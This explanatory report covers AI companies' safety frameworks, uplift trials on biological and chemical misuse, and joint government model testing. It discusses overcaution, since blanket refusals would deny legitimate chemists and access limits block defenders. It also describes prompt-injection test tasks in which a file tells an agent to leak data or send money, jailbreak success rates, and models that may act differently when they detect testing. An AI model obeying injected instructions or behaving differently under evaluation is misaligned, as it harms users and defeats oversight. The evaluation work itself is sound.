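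The difference between the two findings mattered because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development if a model is Critical and the company has not yet specified good enough safeguards. In August, when OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical but could not rule it out, it paused some of the work on the model and continued the rest under stricter controls. By the time it confirmed the finding, it had strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. The framework left OpenAI to decide how much work to stop while the finding was unconfirmed.

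OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model. This was the main evidence that its safeguards had improved. OpenAI also relied on other protections, including programs that look for misuse, because 8.5 per cent of the attempts got past the model's refusals.

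These precautions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a company applies strong safeguards to a model that turns out to be far below the threshold, defenders lose useful help and the public gains little protection.

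Google uses a third kind of finding, the "alert threshold", which is set slightly below a critical level. A model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card, which ConductAtlas reproduces in part, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. Google still kept its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using safeguards this early as part of its standard approach.

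AI companies can strengthen safeguards for different reasons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached one, and Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to one but below it. A table that recorded only whether each company had added safeguards would have the same entry for all three models.

### The companies' reasons for writing their own

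The frameworks have much the same structure. METR compared the policies of twelve AI companies in 2025 and found common elements that included capability thresholds, protection for model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for stopping work. The frameworks differ mostly in the content of these elements.

The companies have good reasons for some of these differences. They use different threat models and disagree about which risks belong in a framework for severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, whereas Google still has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also moved nuclear risks to a category for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. That limit on testing is a reason not to set a precise threshold for them.

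The companies also argue that fixed wording goes out of date. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. In 2026 it stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about a model's safety. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

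This is a good reason to change the tests, but not to leave a threshold without a baseline. Anthropic could revise its own threat model every few months and still specify what it compares each new model with. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare a company's results over time. If Anthropic found in April 2026 that one model was below the threshold for new weapons, and in July that another was above it, the change in wording could account for part of the difference.

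Competition is another reason for flexibility. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. All three frameworks accordingly let a company take rivals' models into account, under different conditions:

- OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.
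- Google may treat the added risk from its own model as low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public.
- Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors if it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

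These clauses make the decision to release a model depend partly on what other companies have done. Two identical models released six months apart could get different safeguards if a rival published a poorly protected model in between.

### Companies that judge themselves

Each company also decides whether its model has crossed its own threshold. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing so much about Astra, but objected that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It argued that nobody outside the company can say whether the label matches another developer's.

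At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether to release a model, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". A critic at GovAI objects that Google's framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

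The companies allow some outside scrutiny. OpenAI invites outside testers when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available, and it planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. Google may involve outside experts "as needed". Anthropic makes a firmer commitment in some cases, and must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own conclusions. A report on a model that was dangerous only in biology would not automatically need such a review.

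Outside ratings give some idea of how thorough the frameworks are. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated several companies' risk management and gave Anthropic the highest score, 35 per cent. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their frameworks, so that comparison is out of date. Such ratings also cover a company's risk management in general, so they cannot show whether a particular model has reached High or a critical capability level.

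Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. In its policy, it warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough. It also wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence, and suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review companies' arguments in the meantime.

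## Measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks

Company thresholds for chemical and biological weapons mostly depend on how much a model helps someone, but no company says how much help is too much. Researchers gather evidence about that help by giving the model an exam, asking specialists to probe it, or running a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not.

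Only a trial with volunteers measures uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI model than without it. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually assign volunteers at random to two groups, one with the model and one without, and treat the difference between the groups as the model's effect. A trial can take months. An exam given to the model needs no volunteers, and a laboratory can repeat it whenever a new model appears.

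### Exams and expert probing

Li and colleagues published an early exam, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), in 2024. It has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which stand in for dangerous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts. GPT-4 already answered about four-fifths of the biology questions correctly that year, so the exam is of little use for distinguishing between the models of 2026. It also tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among four, while people working in a laboratory have to find answers without a list of options.

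The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is harder and more practical. Its 322 questions ask about problems that come up in laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed. A model must mark every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a list of four statements, and about once in 1,000 on a list of ten. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions from their own specialities.

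By 2025, a model could give better written answers to these questions than most specialists. But the test involved no novices and no laboratory work, so it could not show whether a novice would get that advice from the model or be able to follow it.

Newer exams use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in ordinary lab work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but still fell short on some tasks. The data in this exam is closer to what a struggling beginner would show a model, but the exam still tests the model without a human user.

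In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge whether its answers are accurate and useful. They can follow up on a strange answer, which a fixed exam doesn't allow. But they have no comparison group, so they have to guess how far a novice would have got with only a search engine.

Experts' own knowledge can also mislead them when they judge how much a model would help a beginner. A virologist knows what to ask and notices when an answer is wrong, so she may get more help from the model than a beginner would. She may also dismiss a correct answer as trivial because she learned it as a student, even though a beginner would need it.

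### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose 50 people try a task with only the internet, and 5 succeed. Another 50 also have an AI model, and 10 succeed. The success rates are 10 and 20 per cent. Researchers can subtract the first rate from the second, which gives an uplift of 10 percentage points, or divide the second by the first, which gives a ratio of 2.0.

Both figures are uncertain because chance affects who succeeds in such small groups. Statisticians usually express this as a 95 per cent interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For a difference between two success rates, the simplest method starts with the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance:

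√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about -4 to +24 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4.

The trial's best single estimate is that the model doubled people's success rate, but the data are also compatible with a model that makes people slightly less successful and with one that makes them five times as successful. A journalist could truthfully report the doubling and leave out this uncertainty. Because the interval for the difference includes zero, the company that made the model could also truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant effect, without mentioning that the best estimate is a doubling.

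A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the model raised success from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial with 50 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time. Raising the power to 80 per cent would take about 200 people in each group. With 20 successes out of 200 in one group and 40 out of 200 in the other, the ratio would still be 2.0, but the interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 points, so the company could no longer report that it had found no significant difference.

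The choice between a difference and a ratio matters even when the estimates are precise. A ratio of 2.0 could describe an increase from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent, but far more people would succeed in the second case. The ratio is also limited by how many people succeed without AI. If a quarter do, no model can have a ratio above 4, even if everyone succeeds with it.

The difference between two success rates can be small even when a rare event becomes much more likely. If a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, although ten times as many attacks would succeed.

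Some statistical methods produce an odds ratio instead. In the example above, the odds of success are 5 to 45 without the model and 10 to 40 with it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but it can be much larger when success is common. If a model raises the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the ordinary ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the ordinary ratio will greatly overestimate the effect.

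### Trials with written tasks

OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, published two of the first trials in January 2024. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten. The mean accuracy score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

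Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had small teams plan a biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Both trials measured the quality of written work, so their results don't show how many people would have succeeded at a task. There is no obvious way to convert an increase of 0.88 on a ten-point scale into a change in the likelihood of success. Both trials also tested models that are now nearly three years out of date, and they matter today mainly as early examples of the method.

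Companies later ran their own trials. In one that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. These company trials had only 8 to 10 participants, and each tested a single model.

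*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers classed the 57 participants as biology novices and used eight sets of questions and computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several models from different companies and check one against another. Participants could work for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

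Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the question sets also had results from experts who had the internet but no AI, and novices with AI did better than these experts on three of them. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers had deliberately given the novices ample time.

The 4.16 figure may be an odds ratio, because the largest increase on any one set of questions was about fourfold and an overall average should not be higher than that. If the success rate without AI were 20 per cent, a 4.16-fold increase in that rate would bring it to 83 per cent, while an odds ratio of 4.16 would bring it to about 51 per cent. Either would be a large effect, but a government that required stronger safeguards at 60 per cent would require them only in the first case.

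Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. This is a sensible way to allow for differences in ability, since each person is compared with themselves. But several hundred answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from several hundred people. Participants also knew whether they were in the AI condition, which could have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions posted online.

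### A trial in a real laboratory

Written trials don't test physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with that work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks. All of them had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

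The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterward.

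That outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. By the simple method above, the difference between them was -1.4 points, with an interval of roughly -9 to +6. Someone who reads only the ratio will notice that the trial could not rule out a model that more than doubles success, while someone who reads only the difference will notice that the model probably helped no more than about 6 people in every 100.

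The results for single tasks were less clear. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant.

The result for all 153 participants is more reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they measured evidence only for improvement. Two-sided tests, which allow for a change in either direction, would have given weaker evidence.

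Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helped at all. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

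These models seem to have given modest help with parts of the work, but the trial was too small to show whether they helped people finish it. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The real rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

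### DualChem

Chemistry has had fewer public trials than biology. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark that Scale AI built under a research agreement with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Government specialists helped decide what the benchmark should cover.

DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote each question so that it could plausibly come from either an honest researcher or someone with harmful intentions. Other tests often use openly malicious requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

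Scale AI separately measured whether a model answered correctly, whether it recognised that a question was potentially dual-use, whether it refused to answer, and whether its judgement of how dangerous a question was matched that of experts. More than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 per cent.

The models often identified a question as dual-use but still gave a substantive answer. Their ratings of risk severity agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough to handle such questions.

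A low refusal rate on DualChem is not necessarily a fault, though. If 99 of every 100 people who ask a question are students and chemists, a model that always refused would deny all 99 an answer in order to stop the one remaining person. The weak agreement on severity is more worrying, because a model has to identify the most dangerous ambiguous questions before it can limit its caution to them.

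Scale AI also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They answered about 32 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and about 48 per cent with it, a difference of 16 points and a ratio of 1.5. The announcement gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval. If 50 people had each answered one question in each condition, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about -3 to +35 points. With 200 people, it would be about 7 to 25 points.

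### Six trials that are hard to compare

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet only | Written answers on biological threats | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of ten with AI, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams | Internet only | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very small groups | Internet only | Written plan to acquire a biological weapon | Average score of 63 per cent with AI, 25 per cent without |
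| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet only | Exam questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Internet only | Five laboratory tasks | Central tasks completed by 5.2 per cent with AI, 6.6 per cent without |
| DualChem, 2026 | People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry | No AI | Chemistry questions | 48 per cent correct with AI, 32 per cent without |

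The trials found benefits ranging from none to more than fourfold, but they measured different things in different people. For example, they defined "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Their group included programmers and people who had studied English or philosophy, and some participants had worked on testing language models. OpenAI's framework defines a novice as someone with basic relevant training, which would exclude the participants who had studied philosophy.

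The trials also differed in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so their result is closer to inherent risk. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial used models with safeguards, so that result is closer to residual risk. However, 89.6 per cent of those participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which suggests that the safeguards made little difference.

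It is becoming harder to set up a comparison group that uses the internet without AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so Hong and colleagues had to block the summaries on every device and network in the laboratory. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI tools occasionally. An internet without AI is a useful fixed baseline, but it is less and less like the tools attackers have. Researchers could use last year's chatbot as the baseline instead, but that would bring back the "boiling frog" problem.

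NIST has begun to write guidance on such trials. It opened the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) for comment on 24 November 2026. The comment period lasts until 22 February 2027, so American laboratories will not have a final version before then.

NIST started with tests that run without human participants. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until March 2026, and in it NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Uplift trials are harder to standardise than automated tests, because researchers must also agree on whom to recruit, what the comparison group may use and how long participants get.

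Without agreeing on any of these, researchers could improve reporting by publishing how many people were in each group of every trial and how many succeeded. Readers could then calculate the difference, the ratio, the odds ratio and the intervals for themselves. Hong and colleagues published these counts for their main outcome. For trials that mark written work on a scale, researchers would have to publish the spread of scores as well as the averages.

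### Whether written answers predict laboratory success

Trials by Zhang et al. and Hong et al. compared beginners given the leading AI models of mid-2025 with beginners who had only the internet. AI helped greatly with written and computer tasks but made no measurable difference to whether beginners finished laboratory work.

One reason is that a person can hand in a model's written answer almost unchanged. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers. A trial of this kind mostly measures how much of a model's knowledge ends up in the participants' written answers. In a laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong.

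The participants' opinions suggest that "tacit knowledge", the skills people learn only by practice, mattered in the laboratory trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

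Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, those who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so heavier use might not have raised the success rate.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people have overestimated how much inexperience protects against misuse. Based on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills.

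The laboratory trial partly supports this view. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about one in 17 participants overall completed the three central tasks, so learning one basic skill did not mean that someone could do the whole job.

Automation could make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some of its failures. Its creators also did not measure how much it would help a novice.

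### What a harmless task leaves out

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. These tasks can be easier than making a weapon. In the laboratory trial, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set anything up. They worked on separate tasks, some of which the researchers had simplified, and never had to combine them into one complete project.

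Harmless tasks can also be harder in some ways than the dangerous tasks they stand in for. The participants had four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker might take two years, practise every evening and pay a technician. The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, so they were probably less persistent than someone who seriously wanted to cause harm.

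Researchers cannot calculate the net effect of these differences. A trial therefore gives better evidence about whether AI helps with particular skills than about how likely an attack is. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, points out the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. To estimate that risk, an assessor would also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, as with Google's thresholds.

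### Null results after the models have improved

A null result, where a trial finds no effect, is stronger evidence of safety if the trial was large, the participants used the models well and the models are still current. The laboratory trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, and its models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

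*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis done with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, gives a more specific reason for caution. It examines the participants' conversations with the models, concentrating on a step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. This step takes place entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help with it.

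The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step had requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the rest seemed to have lacked the manual skill. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. Another four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method for joining them.

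That left 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more capable than the rest. It also covers only the AI group, so it does not estimate uplift. But it shows that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, could explain part of the null result.

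The distinction matters because models can stop giving bad advice much faster than people can gain practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence makes that plausible, but corrected answers alone don't show how large the increase would be.

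Trials will probably always lag behind the models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of the conversations followed in November. A company deciding whether to release a model next month cannot wait that long. It could instead give its new model the questions that earlier participants asked at the steps where they failed, and see whether the answers have improved. That would take days rather than months, but only another trial with people could show whether a beginner could act on the better answers.

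## Joint government tests and reporting checklists

Uplift trials are hard to compare partly because each research team designs its own. But even laboratories that give the same published test to the same model can get different scores. Since 2024, government institutes from several countries have tested models together to find out why. Researchers have also written checklists of what a company should publish about its tests, so that outsiders can interpret the results.

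### A common name and six principles

The institutes work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (20 November 2024) sets out the network's general principles. The members avoided choosing between their official vocabularies by using "advanced AI systems" as a common name for the EU's general-purpose AI models, the American dual-use foundation models, and what others call frontier AI or advanced generative AI.

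A joint statement can use these four terms for one class of system, but they are not legally interchangeable. The American definition of a dual-use foundation model, then still in force, required a high level of ability at dangerous tasks. The EU counts a model as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, even if they are all harmless.

The network agreed that a risk assessment should be:

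- actionable, so that its results can guide the choice of safeguards
- transparent about its methods and results, as far as possible
- comprehensive, using several methods and linking the results to real harms
- multistakeholder, with experts from outside computer science and people whom the system may affect
- iterative, with repeated assessments before and after release
- reproducible, so that an independent evaluator can repeat it

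The statement specifies no tests or thresholds, and it lets members adapt their assessments to their own laws. Three members had begun trying out the last principle before the statement appeared.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They knew that at least two of their three public benchmarks were probably too easy for it, but they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

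One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The model initially scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore, 94.8 per cent in Britain and 96.4 per cent in the United States, according to the network's report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

The teams then compared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Either difference can lower the score. A program that looks for a number on the last line may miss it if the model adds a closing remark, and a model that reaches the length limit may never give its answer. After the teams dealt with these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent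 with the same model and questions.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the text does not answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain and 77.5 in Singapore, where the instructions were basic. It scored 82.7 in the United States, where the team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt.

All three scores are valid. The lower two are closer to what a casual user would get, and the highest is closer to what a determined user could get. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most relevant, because attackers can improve their prompts too. If a company had set a threshold of 80 on this test, only the American team would have found that the model crossed it.

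### Disagreements about grading

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether test results change with the language used. The network's members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. They then tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

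In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages. But reviewers found grading errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, so some of the apparent similarity may have come from the grader's mistakes. The reviewers also found that detailed instructions still left room for interpretation, even within one language, and asked for more specific marking schemes.

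Grading became even harder in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested agents (models that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves). The published list of participants includes every member except the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the work on cybersecurity.

For the first part, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 160 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group were harmless but vague requests that could lead to a leak, such as sending information to a person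 who shared a name with someone else in the address book. The tools were simulated, so the agent could not send real money or data.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models, each in its best language, behaved safely in about 57 per cent and 35 per cent of tasks. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best rates reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

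The definition of a pass also makes these figures hard to interpret. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing outright. It failed a vague task if it leaked information, refused, or could not operate the tools, so an incompetent agent could get a low safety score without doing anything dangerous. To separate safety from competence, the human reviewers also recorded whether each agent's reasoning was consistent and whether it invented facts.

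Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and for most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers. If the first judge passed 60 of 100 tasks, for example, and all 23 of its disagreements were lenient, the human reviewers would have passed only 37. The real disagreement may be larger than these rates, because the reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked.

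### Three institutes test the same hackers

In the cyber part of the exercise, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the same two open models, labelled Model E and Model F in the published results. The agents attempted tasks from two public collections of hacking exercises, Cybench and InterCode. All three started with identical settings, which gave an agent ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed some settings to measure the effect.

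One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while Model E hardly changed. Testing both models at a high temperature would therefore have made Model F look weaker than it was. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks first and choosing the best ones for each model.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model F tended to stop early, and Model E used the extra tokens unproductively. Newer models might make better use of them, so a test with a limit that was generous in 2025 could underestimate the ability of a model from late 2026.

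Changing a single tool or prompt also made little difference. Faults in the test computers were a larger concern, and the agents ran into them on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, so it isn't obvious how to count them. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks and meets a fault on 24 of the 60 it fails would score 40 per cent if testers count every task, but about 53 per cent if they leave out the 24. The second figure could be too high, because it excludes failures on faulty machines but keeps any successes on them.

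The exercise covered only two models and a few variations, so it could have missed moderate effects. Because the network withheld the models' names, outside researchers cannot repeat the tests exactly.

Governments testing a new commercial model before its release have usually divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests. The American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests of its cyber abilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). NIST used the same phrase for the two institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Dividing the work lets the institutes test more abilities in the short time before a release. But if one institute finds a model good at hacking and the other finds it mediocre, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the tasks,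 the settings or an error.

### How the settings produce the score

The test setup still affects the scores of the newest models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's Astra, scored 100 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison with rival models, but the adapted one gives a better idea of what Astra can do.

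NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now gives the network written guidance on this choice. It recommends that evaluators always grade models in the same way. But they may vary the prompts and settings if they want to know the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than any prompt. Many testers report "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

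1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on every task would solve about 89 per cent of them within ten attempts. A model that always solves the easiest fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 20 per cent with either one attempt or ten. A reader therefore needs the results for each task, not just the average for one attempt, to work out the score for ten.

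The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so one success in ten may be enough. A novice who gets ten different answers to a chemistry question may not know which one is correct, so the share of correct answers is more informative than the chance that at least one is correct.

Careful elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, then report its score on the same set, the prompts may work only for those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts, and the rest only for the final score.

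This precaution can leave few questions for the final test. If testers have 100 questions and use 3 for experiments and 75 for adjusting the prompts, only 22 remain. By the simple method used for uplift trials, a score of 50 per cent on 22 questions has an interval of about 21 points on either side. NAAIMES accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and with a large set of questions testers can keep more of them for the final test.

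Some causes of error are harder to see in the final score. A company that hosts an open model may run a compressed version that performs worse than the original. A model may find the answers online, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read samples of the model's work, keep full records, and investigate if their scores are far from the developer's.

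### What the network has agreed since

The network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain is its coordinator for 2026.

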